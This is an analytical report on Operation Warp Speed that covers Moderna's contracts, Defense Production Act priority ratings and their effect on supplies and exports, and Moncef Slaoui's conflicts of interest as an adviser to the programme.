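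The largest reported waste came from poor manufacturing practices at a plant run by Emergent BioSolutions, a contract manufacturer that made the bulk substance for both the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines. The plant had to close for four months in 2021. Citing a congressional staff report, Bown says that about 195 million Johnson & Johnson doses and 105 million AstraZeneca doses were wasted because they were contaminated or had expired. Although OWS had spread its risk across vaccine technologies, it relied on one factory for both of these vaccines.

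### The Moderna contracts in order

Moderna is the clearest example of the design because the company needed every part. It had never brought a product to market and had no commercial manufacturing of its own. The table gives the awards that Bown lists up to June 2021.

| Date | Amount | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2020 | $430 million | Development of the vaccine |
| 24 May 2020 | $53 million | More manufacturing capacity |
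| 25 July 2020 | $472 million | The phase 3 trial |
| 11 August 2020 | $1,525 million | 100 million doses, with options for 400 million more |
| 11 December 2020 | $1,667 million | 100 million doses |
| 11 February 2021 | $1,750 million | 100 million doses |
| 12 March 2021 | $63 million | Studies of adolescents and of boosters for adults |
| 18 April 2021 | $236 million | Higher costs of clinical studies |
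| 15 June 2021 | $144 million | Trials in children under 12 |
| 15 June 2021 | $3,304 million | 200 million doses |

The first two entries add up to the $483 million that Moderna (2020) announced in April as a single award. The government paid in stages, and the April contract set milestones at which officials would decide whether to continue. The July award was another stage, which Moderna (2020) announced as an addition to the April award to support a larger phase 3 trial. By then the government had committed $955 million in push funding but still had no right to any set number of doses.

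The August contract added the pull by ordering the production, release and delivery of 100 million doses (DOD 2020). The price was $12.25 a dose, plus $3 if the FDA authorized the vaccine by 31 January 2021. With the bonus, the order comes to $1,525 million, so the total in the table includes it. The FDA authorized the vaccine on 18 December, six weeks before the deadline, which earned Moderna the $300 million bonus.

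Moderna could now hire contract manufacturers. Lonza made the bulk substance in New Hampshire, and Catalent filled the vials in Indiana. In September the government added a priority rating to its contract with Moderna, which moved the company's orders ahead of unrated ones at its suppliers.

The government used its first option on 11 December, a week before authorization. By then Moderna had reported strong trial results, so this purchase carried much less risk than the one in August. The options let the government decide how much to buy after it had learned more, without negotiating a new contract. Later doses cost more, about $16.50 to $17.50 each. By June, DOD (2021) put its requirement at up to 500 million doses, matching the total in the table.

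The awards total about $9.6 billion, of which $8.2 billion bought doses. The riskiest commitments were much smaller. Before anyone had seen phase 3 results, the government had agreed to spend about $2.5 billion on Moderna.

### What became of the six

| Candidate | Federal awards in 2020 | Outcome in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech (mRNA) | $4.0 billion, for doses only | Authorized 11 December 2020 |
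| Moderna (mRNA) | $4.1 billion | Authorized 18 December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson (adenovirus) | $2.0 billion | Authorized 27 February 2021, with limited use later |
| Novavax (protein) | $1.7 billion | Authorized in July 2022 |
| AstraZeneca (adenovirus) | $1.6 billion | Never authorized |
| Sanofi–GSK (protein) | $2.1 billion | Never authorized |

The two mRNA vaccines came first and supplied almost all the early doses. In April 2021 federal health agencies recommended pausing use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six reported cases of a rare, severe type of blood clot. Manufacturing slowed Novavax. It was running a phase 3 trial in early 2021, but GAO placed it two levels below Pfizer and Moderna because it had not finished scaling up and validating its production process.

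The last three candidates in the table had no American authorization by the end of 2021, when the joint command closed. Their 2020 awards came to about $5.3 billion, which is roughly what the government agreed to pay to insure against the failure of the others. Some of that money was still useful because it funded trials that helped other countries assess these vaccines.

### What the programme was worth

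Supporters often compare the budget with the cost of the pandemic. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers forecast in 2020 that the pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion, which others converted into $26 billion a day. D'Souza and colleagues point out that the $18 billion budget is less than one day's loss; it equals about 17 hours. The Institute for Progress uses a cost of $13 billion and gets 12 hours. Two of the programme's officials put the spending at $26–30 billion, which is about a day's loss.

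The choice of budget figure hardly matters, but comparing the budget with the pandemic's daily loss leaves out how much sooner vaccines arrived because of OWS and how much of that loss they removed. The programme's benefit depended on both. If vaccines removed a tenth of the loss, or $2.6 billion a day, OWS had to bring them forward by about a week to recover $18 billion, which is still an easy test to pass.

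The $26 billion also includes a money value for deaths and illness as well as lost output, so most of it would never have returned to the Treasury. The $18 billion leaves out costs that others paid, including a decade of public research on coronaviruses and mRNA, and €475 million that BioNTech received from the European Union and the German government. The comparison leaves out the chance of failure, which officials had to consider when they signed the contracts. It also cannot show whether it was worth funding the sixth candidate or spending the last billion dollars, because it treats the programme as a single purchase.

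Steele and colleagues (2022), whom D'Souza and colleagues cite, estimated that the vaccines prevented 235,000 deaths and 1.6 million hospitalizations in the United States in the first ten months of vaccination. Such estimates compare the actual toll with a modelled toll without vaccines, so they depend on assumptions about how many people would have caught the virus and how well the vaccines protected them. The Institute for Progress gives an estimate of 140,000 lives saved by May 2021, a shorter period, and credits them all to OWS.

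D'Souza and colleagues value the 235,000 deaths at $11.3 million each, a figure federal agencies use to weigh the benefits of safety measures. The total is about $2.7 trillion, nearly 150 times the $18 billion budget.

But both estimates compare the actual outcome with a country that had no vaccines at all, so they measure the effect of the vaccines rather than of OWS. Without OWS, Americans would probably still have had vaccines, but later or in smaller quantities, because Pfizer had paid for its own development and other governments were funding candidates too. Measuring the programme's effect would require a comparison with that slower rollout, which neither estimate makes.

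At $11.3 million a life, the programme had to prevent only about 1,600 deaths to justify its $18 billion cost. That is less than 1 percent of the deaths that Steele and colleagues estimated the vaccines prevented. Because so small a share is enough, we cannot tell from the totals which parts of the design mattered. The totals would look just as good if the purchase orders had produced nearly all the benefit and the development money very little.

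## Priority ratings under the Defense Production Act

The 2020 contracts gave vaccine makers money, but the companies could still have to wait behind a supplier's other customers. HHS and DOD used priority ratings under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to move the vaccine makers' orders ahead. Most companies with ratings found them useful. The ratings also pushed back other buyers' orders in the United States and abroad, and they caused a diplomatic dispute in the spring of 2021.

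### How a rating works

Title I of the Act lets the president require firms to accept certain contracts, and to fill them ahead of others, when he deems this necessary or appropriate for the national defense. Congress has widened the meaning of that term. As GAO explains, it now covers emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, so a vaccine contract can qualify. A 2012 executive order divided the power among several departments by sector. HHS received authority over health resources and issued its rules in 2015.

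Bown describes how those rules rank orders. An ordinary commercial order is unrated. A DO rating, for orders critical to national defence, puts an order ahead of all unrated ones. A DX rating, for the most urgent programmes, puts an order ahead of both and needs cabinet-level approval. In 2018 only 13 defence programmes had a DX rating, among them the Minuteman III missile and Air Force One. The vaccine contracts received DO ratings. The government can also issue a particular firm a priorities directive, which overrides every order the firm already holds, including DX orders.

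A firm with a rated contract must put the rating on the orders it places with its own suppliers, and those suppliers must do the same with theirs. Officials can therefore rate one contract with a vaccine maker and reach the makers of its filters, tubing and chemicals without knowing who they are. A firm that receives a directive, however, cannot extend it to its suppliers unless the government expressly allows this.

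Buyers may not use a rating to get goods earlier than they need them or to get more than the rated contract requires. They also may not use it to buy production equipment or expand a plant unless HHS has specifically rated that purchase. Suppliers may not charge more for rated orders or attach terms that discriminate between rated and unrated customers.

A supplier must turn down a rated order if existing orders with an equal or higher rating would prevent it from delivering on time. Otherwise it generally has to accept, and firms that disobey face fines and jail time. The Act also protects a supplier from liability for damages if a rated order forces it to break or delay an unrated contract.

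### An invented order for bioreactor bags

Suppose a company makes bioreactor bags, the sterile plastic liners for tanks in which drug makers grow cells. It can finish 500 bags by 1 November and 100 a week after that. Three customers each want 300 bags by 1 November. Cedar, which makes an arthritis drug, orders first, without a rating. A few days later Alder and then Birch, vaccine makers with DO-rated government contracts, place their orders.

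1. Alder's order carries the DO rating from its government contract, so the bag maker must put it ahead of Cedar's. Cedar can still expect 200 bags on time.
2. Birch's order has the same rating but arrives after Alder's. The bag maker cannot supply all 300 by 1 November without taking bags from Alder, so it must refuse the order as written. Birch orders again, asking for 200 bags by 1 November and 100 a week later. Cedar now gets nothing on time.
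3. To make the bags, the company needs plastic film. It puts the DO rating on its film order, and the film supplier must serve it before an unrated food-packaging firm.
4. Birch complains to HHS that its plant is ready and Alder's is not. The HHS rules provide a fast procedure for such disputes. HHS could issue a directive telling the bag maker to ship some of Alder's bags to Birch.

If HHS does not intervene, the deliveries look like this.

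| Buyer | Without any ratings | With DO ratings for Alder and Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 300 by 1 November | 300 by 29 November |
| Alder | 200 by 1 November, 100 by 8 November | 300 by 1 November |
| Birch | 300 by 29 November | 200 by 1 November, 100 by 8 November |

Cedar waits four more weeks and cannot claim damages from the bag maker. Alder cannot use its rating to order next year's bags or to buy the steel tanks that hold them. The bag maker ships 900 bags by 29 November with or without the rating. Ratings change who gets the bags first, but the supplier makes no more of them unless someone also pays for a new production line.

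### What the departments rated

HHS had little practice with this power when the pandemic began. Bown cites a federal estimate that DOD placed about 300,000 rated orders a year for military purchases. The Department of Homeland Security placed fewer than 400 in 2019, mostly for hurricanes and other disasters. In 2008 GAO had advised HHS and other civilian departments to consider rating contracts in advance for likely emergency needs. In 2020 HHS officials said their contracting staff still had little training or experience in using the Act. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which was buying masks and other protective equipment, had four full-time employees in its Defense Production Act office. It borrowed 26 more people, many of whom needed training.

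From March 2020 to September 2021, federal agencies placed 73 ratings on contracts and orders for the pandemic response, by GAO's count.

| What the rated contracts covered | March–June 2020 | July–September 2020 | October–December 2020 | January–September 2021 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks, ventilators and other medical supplies | 22 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Vaccine supplies, such as vials and syringes | 3 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 20 |
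| Vaccines and treatments | 0 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 17 |
| Tests | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| All | 25 | 18 | 15 | 15 | 73 |

The table shows 12 ratings for vaccine supplies by the end of 2020, while officials had reported 18 rated supply contracts to GAO. The higher figure may include the six rated contracts with the vaccine makers. Both numbers are tiny compared with DOD's 300,000. The comparison fairly reflects experience with ratings, but it is a poor guide to their effect because each rated vaccine contract led to further rated orders down its supply chain.

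The evidence that ratings shortened waits comes mainly from companies that benefited from them. Vaccine makers told GAO that ratings helped them keep a steady flow of supplies, and most of the other company representatives GAO interviewed also thought ratings sped up deliveries. That fits the waits of 4 to 12 weeks that one vaccine plant had reported. But GAO did not measure how much such waits fell once a contract had a rating, and its small sample consisted of firms with federal awards, whose answers would have differed from those of a firm in Cedar's position.

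At least one affected firm, Horizon Therapeutics, disclosed the disruption publicly. Catalent, a contract manufacturer, had to break its unrated contract to fill vials of Horizon's thyroid eye disease drug, Tepezza, because a vaccine company had passed it a rated order. According to Bown, nobody knows how many other contracts suppliers broke. A vaccine maker also warned GAO that ratings could reduce supplies of other lifesaving medicines, such as the seasonal flu vaccine.

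### When too many orders have a rating

A priority rating helps a company less when its competitors hold the same one. In the spring of 2020, more than 10 companies with rated contracts were trying to buy meltblown fabric, which is used in both N95 masks and ventilators. Because their equal ratings did not determine whose order came first, HHS officials worked with the companies to find other suppliers and other ways of making the fabric, GAO reported. HHS then wrote a template for staff to assess how a proposed rating would affect other contracts, and several departments began meeting to compare plans. They discussed whether rated orders of liquid oxygen for hospitals would leave too little for water treatment plants and space launches. They also had to make sure there was enough resin for both syringes and fire hoses.

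Vaccine inputs caused the same difficulty, and military staff helped to ration them. The head of MilliporeSigma, a large supplier, said in January 2021 that his company was in nearly daily contact with "colonels and majors", the drug companies and their contract manufacturers. Bown doubts that this rationing could be efficient. Ideally the scarce filters would have gone to the plants making the vaccines most likely to win authorization, but the officials who allocated supplies worked separately from the FDA, which judged the vaccines. This separation protected the FDA's decisions but probably made the rationing less efficient. The loss was small, since officials could still see from public trial results which vaccines were ahead.

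The command had to deal with some shortages by other means. General Perna sent contracted military planes to France, Germany and Belgium for specialized equipment that would have taken weeks to arrive by sea. Officials told GAO that they had asked the State Department to speed up visas for foreign technicians who could install and test such equipment. They also arranged for 16 DOD staff to work in quality control at two vaccine plants until the plants could hire their own people.

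Pfizer refused a rated contract in July 2020, when it agreed to sell the government 100 million doses. It made the vaccine in its own American plants, where it had made room by moving existing medicines to outside contractors, so it did not need the government's help to get factory space. But it still had to buy the same kinds of materials as its competitors, whose orders now came first. In December Pfizer's chief executive publicly asked for help under the Act, and the company's new contract of 22 December included a DO rating for raw materials, consumables and parts. In February 2021 the Biden administration extended the rating to filling pumps and filtration units. Bown says only that the other companies' priority was "perhaps" the cause of Pfizer's trouble, but the episode suggests that once five of six competitors have ratings, the sixth will find it hard to do without one.

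### Why Europe and India overtook American production

By the end of February 2021 American plants had supplied the government with about 100 million doses, a total that no other economy except China had reached. The European Union's cumulative output passed that of the United States in May, and India's did so in June. By the end of the year European plants had made over 2.5 billion doses, Indian plants 1.6 billion and American plants about 1 billion. Bown set out to explain this change.

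His figures come from Airfinity, a data company that estimates output from deliveries, and he calls them imperfect. The gap is too large to be a measurement error, though population explains part of it. India has more than four times as many people as the United States and needed far more doses. But the European Union has only about a third more people than the United States and made two and a half times as many doses.

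Bown names several causes of the slowdown, including the contracts, the companies' incentives, politics and shortages of materials, and says that their relative importance still needs research. The government had ordered enough vaccine for Americans, and by March 2021 it could expect to have enough. President Biden announced on 11 March that every adult would be eligible for vaccination by 1 May. Any further expansion of production in the United States would have served other countries, and no American contract paid for it. Pfizer and Moderna had little reason to build plants large enough to supply the whole world, because those plants would stand idle once the pandemic ended.

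The companies did expand, but mostly in Europe. By the end of 2021, European plants had supplied nearly three times as many Pfizer–BioNTech doses as American plants had. Bown attributes this partly to the 2020 contracts, which gave the US government the first doses made in the United States. He argues that companies could not tell when their American plants would be free to export, so they built parallel supply chains elsewhere. He infers this from the companies' incentives. Public funding is another possible explanation, since Germany and the European Commission were also paying for capacity in Europe. The closure of the Emergent plant cut American output further.

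Bown thinks the government could not have used the Act to force Pfizer and Moderna to expand, because under the HHS rules a supplier only has to accept rated orders up to the quantity it sold in the previous two years, and neither company had sold a COVID-19 vaccine before December 2020. He may be reading the rules too broadly. The sentence he quotes begins "if, however" and refers to "these items", so it appears to qualify a narrower provision about certain kinds of goods. His conclusion does not depend on that reading, though, because a priority rating changes which orders a factory fills first and cannot supply the money, staff and machines for a larger factory. He adds that coercion might have discouraged the companies from developing vaccines against new variants.

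He suggests that in early 2021 the government could have combined other countries' orders into new contracts that paid companies to add capacity. The programme's senior counsel had said in December 2020 that companies could use the Act only for US government orders. The government could get round this limit by ordering doses itself and giving them away, which it eventually did. On 30 July 2021 it agreed to pay Pfizer $3.5 billion for 500 million doses for COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines. The contract apparently did not require Pfizer to add capacity, so those doses had to wait their turn for the capacity that already existed.

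Bown recognizes that larger payments would have been hard to defend in public while both companies were making enormous profits. It is also unclear how much larger payments would have helped in early 2021, when companies could not get enough materials for their existing plants.

### Did fixed prices worsen the shortages?

In an ordinary shortage, suppliers raise prices and use the extra income to add production. Bown argues that the rules on rated orders may have weakened this response. Vaccine makers had to pass their ratings on to input suppliers, who could not charge extra for rated orders. A supplier that expected this restriction to last had less reason to build a new production line if the price was too low to pay for it.

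The argument is plausible, but he offers no price data to test it, and there are reasons to think the effect was modest. The rule forbids discrimination between customers but does not cap prices, and Congress let the Act's original power to control prices expire in 1953. So a supplier could in principle have raised its price for everyone, although it might have hesitated after a March 2020 executive order against price gouging on scarce medical goods. Suppliers also announced expansions while the ratings were in force. Pall, which makes filters and other equipment, said in January 2021 that it was investing $114 million and adding 1,100 jobs.

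Higher prices might not have persuaded suppliers anyway, because they, like the vaccine makers, worried that demand would collapse when the pandemic ended. The shortages were also worldwide and had other causes. ABEC, which makes giant bioreactors and disposable bags for them, took 16 to 18 weeks to deliver bags in May 2021. Its vice president said that many customers reported waiting 10 to 12 months, which suggests that other suppliers were even slower. AstraZeneca worsened the shortages by planning to use the same equipment and materials in all 20 plants that made its vaccine. This helped keep the product consistent but concentrated demand on a few suppliers.

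The remedy is to pay input suppliers directly to expand, and the government did some of this. In October 2020 it gave Cytiva, which supplied many of the vaccine companies, $32 million to make more bioreactors, mixer bags and the liquids in which cells grow. It also supported makers of glass vials, syringes and needles. GAO counted $230 million in federal spending up to September 2021 on three projects to expand production of vaccine supplies. That is less than 2 percent of the $12.8 billion in initial awards to the vaccine companies.

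Officials did not know enough in 2020 to spend much more money well. Nobody had made mRNA vaccines at commercial scale, so they could hardly foresee a shortage of lipid nanoparticles, the fatty particles that carry the mRNA into cells. They also knew little about Pfizer's suppliers until the company received a rated contract in December. Bown's strongest point is therefore that by the time officials could see which inputs were scarce, new production lines were months away.

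### The dispute over exports

Suppliers in the United States also sold to vaccine makers in Europe and India whose orders, like Cedar's, had no ratings. When the Biden administration publicized Pfizer's new ratings in February 2021, other governments and companies objected. In April the chief executive of the Serum Institute of India, which made more doses that year than all American plants combined, accused the administration of an "export embargo". The heads of India's Biological E., Germany's CureVac, and Novavax also complained. President Emmanuel Macron of France accused the United States of banning exports of vaccine ingredients.

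There was no export ban. Bown calls the accusation factually incorrect and cites evidence that American suppliers kept shipping to the Serum Institute and other Indian manufacturers. He thinks the ratings gave foreign plants that missed their delivery promises an obvious scapegoat, when the real problem was a global shortage of bags and filters.

The complaint was still partly valid. Even without an export ban, a rated order can delay an unrated foreign order by months, and the foreign buyer may not be able to tell the delay from a ban. Officials in Washington knew which inputs American plants needed but had no comparable information about plants in Pune or Tübingen, so they could not judge whether a filter would produce more doses there. Bown therefore concludes that their allocation was "almost certainly suboptimal" for the world.

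The administration responded by working with the European Commission from March 2021, and with India from April, to share out scarce inputs, some of which it sent to the Serum Institute and CureVac. On 4 June it also removed the priority ratings from the contracts of AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi–GSK. None of the three had an authorized vaccine in the United States, so removing the ratings did Americans little harm. Until then, however, the ratings had reserved scarce materials for vaccines that Americans were not yet receiving. Bown attributes the decision partly to the political dispute but does not estimate how many more doses foreign plants made as a result.

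Bown and the global health scholar Thomas Bollyky had proposed an international agreement under which countries would jointly subsidize vaccines and their inputs, but governments did not adopt it. Without it, each government had reason to pay only for the capacity its own population needed.

### The Act's legal status in December 2026

Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary. Congress reauthorized the temporary parts in 2018 until 30 September 2025, then let them lapse that October and November. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950 and one other lapse in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991, which included the Gulf War.

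Three short extensions followed the 2025 lapse. A law of November 2025 restored the Act until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The annual defence authorization law then extended it to 30 September 2026. In early September 2026 the president signed a stopgap spending law that extends it to 11 December, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. At the end of October, the law firm Holland & Knight wrote in Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) that Congress might pass another short extension into 2027 or deal with some of the expiring laws in a larger package.

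At the start of December 2026, the power to issue priority ratings was in force under a temporary extension with only days left. The clause that protects suppliers from damages claims is permanent, so a firm that broke a contract to fill a rated order would keep its defence even if the rest of the Act lapsed.

*The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a House bill that would extend the Act for longer, until 30 September 2031. A House committee approved it by 41 votes to none in April, but no senator had introduced a companion bill by mid-August. The House bill would let the president use Title I only during a national emergency he had declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. This condition would also apply to any use of Title I on AI developers. It would not have delayed any of Operation Warp Speed's ratings, because the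 public health and national emergency declarations were both in place by 13 March 2020, two months before the operation began.

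## Moncef Slaoui and the conflicts of interest of industry leaders in government

Purchase contracts and priority ratings let officials favour some vaccine companies over others. When President Trump introduced Moncef Slaoui as the programme's chief adviser on 15 May 2020, Slaoui had investments in two companies that would receive its awards. Within a week HHS said that he had sold one holding. He kept the other throughout his time in the job, as his legal status allowed.

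Slaoui had spent about thirty years at GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). He left in 2017 and joined Moderna's board the same year, where he chaired the product development committee. He also became a partner in Medicxi, a venture capital firm that invests in biotechnology.

### What he sold and what he kept

Moderna apparently paid its directors partly in stock options, rights to buy shares later at a preset price. KFF Health News' *How Pharma Money Colors Operation Warp Speed's Quest to Defeat COVID* traced Slaoui's options through company filings. He had accumulated 137,168 since 2018, and Moderna granted him 18,270 more at the end of April 2020, thirteen days after the company won its first large federal award. Slaoui said Azar first offered him the job on 6 May, and that the April options lapsed when he left the board. HHS declined to confirm the dates.

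At the White House on Friday 15 May, Slaoui said he had recently seen early data from a vaccine trial that made him more confident of success. He did not name the company. On Monday Moderna announced promising early results and its shares rose 20 percent, the Los Angeles Times (2020) reported. HHS said the same day that Slaoui was selling his stake. He would donate any gain in its value since the evening of 14 May to cancer research, according to CNN (2020).

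Published values for this stake range from about $5.5 million to $12.4 million because they measure different things. The highest is the price of all the shares his options covered, without subtracting what he would have had to pay for them, which was $14.34 each for one batch. KFF Health News subtracted that cost and valued the older options at about $7 million on 14 May and $9.1 million on 18 May. Kim and Faulders (2020), in *Coronavirus vaccine czar to divest some holdings amid conflict concerns*, also reported that he could use only about half his options and would probably forfeit the rest. Their estimate of just over $5.5 million is therefore probably the closest to what he received.

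His donation did not include his gains from the earlier rise in Moderna's shares, including the jump after the federal award in April. Outsiders could not confirm the sale because Slaoui had already left the board, so he did not have to report it to the securities regulator, and HHS declined to provide documents.

Slaoui refused to sell his GSK shares, worth just under $10 million. Gulf News' *Trump's vaccine czar has vast ties to drug industry, posing possible conflicts* (2020), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, quotes him as saying, "I said I cannot take the job if I have to sell them." He called the shares his retirement. At the end of July the programme awarded up to $2.1 billion to Sanofi and GSK for their joint vaccine.

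HHS's answer was a promise by Slaoui to donate to NIH any gain in his GSK shares beyond that of an index of drug companies while he was in the job. If his $10 million holding had risen by 20 percent and the index by 15 percent, he would have owed $500,000 and kept $1.5 million. If both had risen by 20 percent, he would have owed nothing. He also kept the dividends.

Clyburn (2020), who chaired the House subcommittee on the coronavirus crisis, obtained the terms of the donation and called them "toothless". They allowed Slaoui to leave the money to NIH in a will and delay payment until the "last death" of himself and his wife. ProPublica noted that he was 61 and she was 50. GSK's shares and the index had both fallen between the time he took the job and that September, so he had made no capital gain from GSK over that period.

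### Why the ordinary rules did not apply

NIH hired Slaoui as a contractor through Advanced Decision Vectors, a Virginia consulting firm that also supplied three other advisers to the programme. SAM Daily's *HHS Consulting Services* (2020), a copy of the federal award notice, dates the award to 17 May and values it at $690,909. Slaoui's own fee was $1,000, although officials had said it was $1, and HHS said he would never bill for it.

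How federal conflict-of-interest law applies to a person depends heavily on their employment status. A special government employee is a temporary expert or consultant whom an agency may employ for up to 130 days a year.

| | Regular employee | Special government employee | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | None | 130 days in any 365 | Set by the contract |
| Criminal conflict-of-interest statute | Applies | Applies | Generally does not apply |
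| Financial disclosure | Public for senior officials | Required, sometimes confidentially | Only what the contract requires |
| Ways to keep a conflicting investment | Recusal or a written waiver | Recusal or a written waiver | Whatever the contract allows |

The criminal statute, section 208 of Title 18, bars employees from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they have a financial interest. An employee with such an interest can sell the investment, stay out of the matter (recusal), or obtain a waiver, a written finding that the interest is acceptable. Warren, Blumenthal and Jayapal (2020) pointed out in an August letter to Azar that the statute covers recommendations and advice as well as decisions. Without a waiver, an employee with Slaoui's GSK shares could not have advised on the award to Sanofi and GSK.

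Contractors may not perform "inherently governmental functions", such as committing the United States to a contract. HHS defended Slaoui's status as a contractor by saying that he only advised and would not decide on grants, contracts or licences. In an October interview with the *New York Times*, Slaoui also said that he was not a decision-maker. But he said that he and his colleagues discussed the science, reached a common view and made the decision, adding, "I do influence those decisions." Admirers of the programme had credited him and General Perna with running it almost without needing permission, which is hard to reconcile with HHS's account.

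### The complaints and the inspector general's reply

The consumer group Public Citizen and its partner Lower Drug Prices Now complained to HHS's inspector general on 28 May. They argued that Slaoui was an employee, whatever his contract said, because he led a federal programme under federal supervision. Holman and Jorge report in *Second Request, Employment Status of Moncef Slaoui* that the inspector general's first answer, on 13 July, dismissed the complaint because Slaoui would probably serve more than 130 days and so could not be a special government employee. The Hill's *Trump vaccine czar will not be required to disclose pharma ties* reported the dismissal as a decision that he need not sell or disclose his investments.

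The answer did not settle whether HHS had classified Slaoui correctly. If he was an employee, serving more than 130 days would have made him a regular employee with stricter obligations, not a contractor. On 31 July the office wrote again but left the question open, saying that it had no authority to change anyone's employment status. According to Public Citizen's *HHS Feels Heat on Vaccine Development Conflicts of Interest*, it suggested that the groups try HHS's personnel and ethics offices, or the government-wide agencies for personnel and ethics.

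In their complaint to HHS and the government's personnel office, Holman and Jorge listed three criteria for federal employment: appointment to the civil service, a federal function and supervision by a federal official. Slaoui seems to have met the last two, but he did not formally meet the first because HHS had bought his services instead of appointing him. If that exempts him from the ethics laws, an agency can exempt almost any adviser the same way.

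In September Clyburn drew attention to the other three advisers. Two of them, William Erhardt and Rachel Harrigan, had reported holdings in Pfizer. According to the forms, the government had determined that none of the companies listed was involved in products against COVID-19. This was wrong for Pfizer, which had announced its vaccine project in March. Slaoui's form also listed securities in Lonza, which had agreed to make Moderna's vaccine. HHS replied that he had left Lonza's board before he received any equity, which is hard to reconcile with the form.

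Clyburn asked Advanced Decision Vectors for its records and received four documents totaling 18 pages. The firm refused to provide more without a subpoena. HHS released Slaoui's contract to the press only at the end of October, more than five months after he started.

Slaoui resigned in January 2021 at the request of President-elect Biden's team, according to press reports that he confirmed to CNBC. Fierce Pharma quotes him as saying it was time to return to his "private life and private business". He offered to stay for about a month to help with the transition. The reports link his departure to the change of administration, not to any finding about his investments.

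### Did his investments change a decision?

The complaints showed that Slaoui had an interest in the programme's choices and could influence them, but they did not identify a decision that he had skewed.

The $2.1 billion award to Sanofi and GSK is the obvious one to examine. The companies had announced their partnership in April, before Slaoui's appointment, and theirs was one of the few large protein vaccine projects available. The programme wanted two candidates on each technology, and the other protein candidate, from Novavax, had won $1.6 billion earlier in July, on top of $60 million in June. The Sanofi–GSK award does not look unusual by comparison. Their vaccine later fell behind and never won American authorization, but officials could not have known that in July.

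Slaoui's likely gain from his GSK shares was also small. GSK had about five billion ordinary shares, and KFF Health News put his holding at nearly 500,000 when he retired, or 0.01 percent of the company. Even if the whole $2.1 billion had been profit for GSK, his portion would have been about $210,000. His Moderna options were a more serious conflict, because Moderna was a small company whose value depended on this vaccine. The options gained about $2 million in two trading days in May. The government made its first award to Moderna before he joined, and the larger ones after HHS said he had sold the options.

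This is reassuring but far from conclusive. Warren and colleagues argued in October that Slaoui might avoid decisions that hurt GSK, perhaps without realizing it. Such a bias would affect which questions he asked about GSK's candidate, or how hard he pressed its competitors. It could be detected only in records of the meetings where officials compared the candidates, not in what HHS released about his contract.

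### The argument that only industry had the knowledge

HHS's main defence was that the programme needed people like Slaoui. Sarah Arbes, an assistant secretary, told Clyburn that there were very few qualified candidates and that it was "virtually impossible" to find experienced ones without such investments. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor and former securities regulator, agreed that governments often could not get the best people if they tried to avoid all conflicts. He thought they should manage conflicts through recusal.

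Virginia Canter, an ethics lawyer at a watchdog group, replied that the administration could have looked for someone in public health, at NIH or in universities. Those places had many vaccine scientists but few people who had taken vaccines through large trials and into manufacturing. HHS was probably right that it needed someone from industry.

HHS needed Slaoui's knowledge, but it did not have to accept his terms. It could have hired him as an employee, published his holdings and kept him out of GSK matters, or tried to justify a waiver. The contract was faster and more private. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told NPR's *After Months Of Questions, A Key Operation Warp Speed Adviser's Contract Emerges* that it was probably quicker than putting Slaoui through the ethics process, and that its terms were fairly standard.

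### Two other groups of insiders

During the Second World War many business executives worked for the government for a dollar a year while their companies kept paying their salaries. Some joined the War Production Board, which controlled scarce materials and decided what factories could make. The rules were meant to keep them from deciding matters that directly affected their own firms. A Senate committee under Harry Truman objected in 1942 that they would still tend to favour large companies like their own. Donald Nelson, the board's chairman and a former Sears, Roebuck executive, answered that he could not do without them, and the committee reluctantly let him keep them. Selling shares would not have met Truman's objection or removed any loyalty Slaoui felt to GSK after three decades.

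In 2025 the White House took a different legal route with David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks was a special government employee, so the criminal conflict-of-interest statute applied to him, and the White House counsel waived it. The waiver of 5 March 2025, as The Lever quotes it, covered matters "of general applicability" concerning the digital asset industry, meaning policies that affect the whole industry rather than a contract with one company. Slaoui's job was to compare individual companies, so a waiver with that wording would not have been enough for him.

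Before he took office, Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, sold over $200 million of investments related to digital assets, NBC New York reported. But they kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to an NPR report carried by The Public's Radio. In that report, Kathleen Clark, a government ethics scholar, called his waivers "sham ethics waivers" because they lacked an objective analysis. According to a letter to the federal ethics office, posted by the Senate Banking Committee, the public could not check the waiver's claims because Sacks's disclosure form was not available. In September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office asked him whether he had exceeded the time limit for his temporary post.

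The Sacks waiver was public, so critics could challenge its terms, whereas Slaoui's critics spent months trying to obtain his. But publication did not provide an independent check, because the official who granted the waiver worked for Trump, as Sacks did, and Trump had fired the director of the Office of Government Ethics a month earlier.

### What stronger safeguards would have cost

Selling the GSK shares would have taken days, as the Moderna sale apparently did. The main drawback of requiring a sale was that Slaoui might have refused the job. Ahuja and colleagues estimated the value of earlier vaccine production at $390 billion for three months, or about $30 billion a week, so even a short delay to the programme would have cost far more than Slaoui could have gained from GSK. A search for another adviser might not have delayed it that much, since BARDA was already funding vaccines. If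 Slaoui had been a regular employee, he could have asked to defer the capital gains tax on a forced sale.

HHS could have written Slaoui a recusal from GSK matters in a day, and Matthew Hepburn, who directed the vaccine work, could have handled that company. But the six candidates competed for the same money and materials, so a strict recusal would have kept Slaoui out of any meeting that ranked GSK's vaccine against the others, and the programme had hired him largely to make such comparisons.

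Writing and publishing waivers for Slaoui would have taken perhaps a week or two, because HHS's ethics staff had already reviewed most of his affiliations by 20 May. A waiver for a $10 million holding would have been hard to justify in writing, which is a good reason to require one. Secrecy also took up time. Slaoui complained in July that the attacks on his ethics distracted him and his teams, and many of the questions were about terms that HHS could have published in May.

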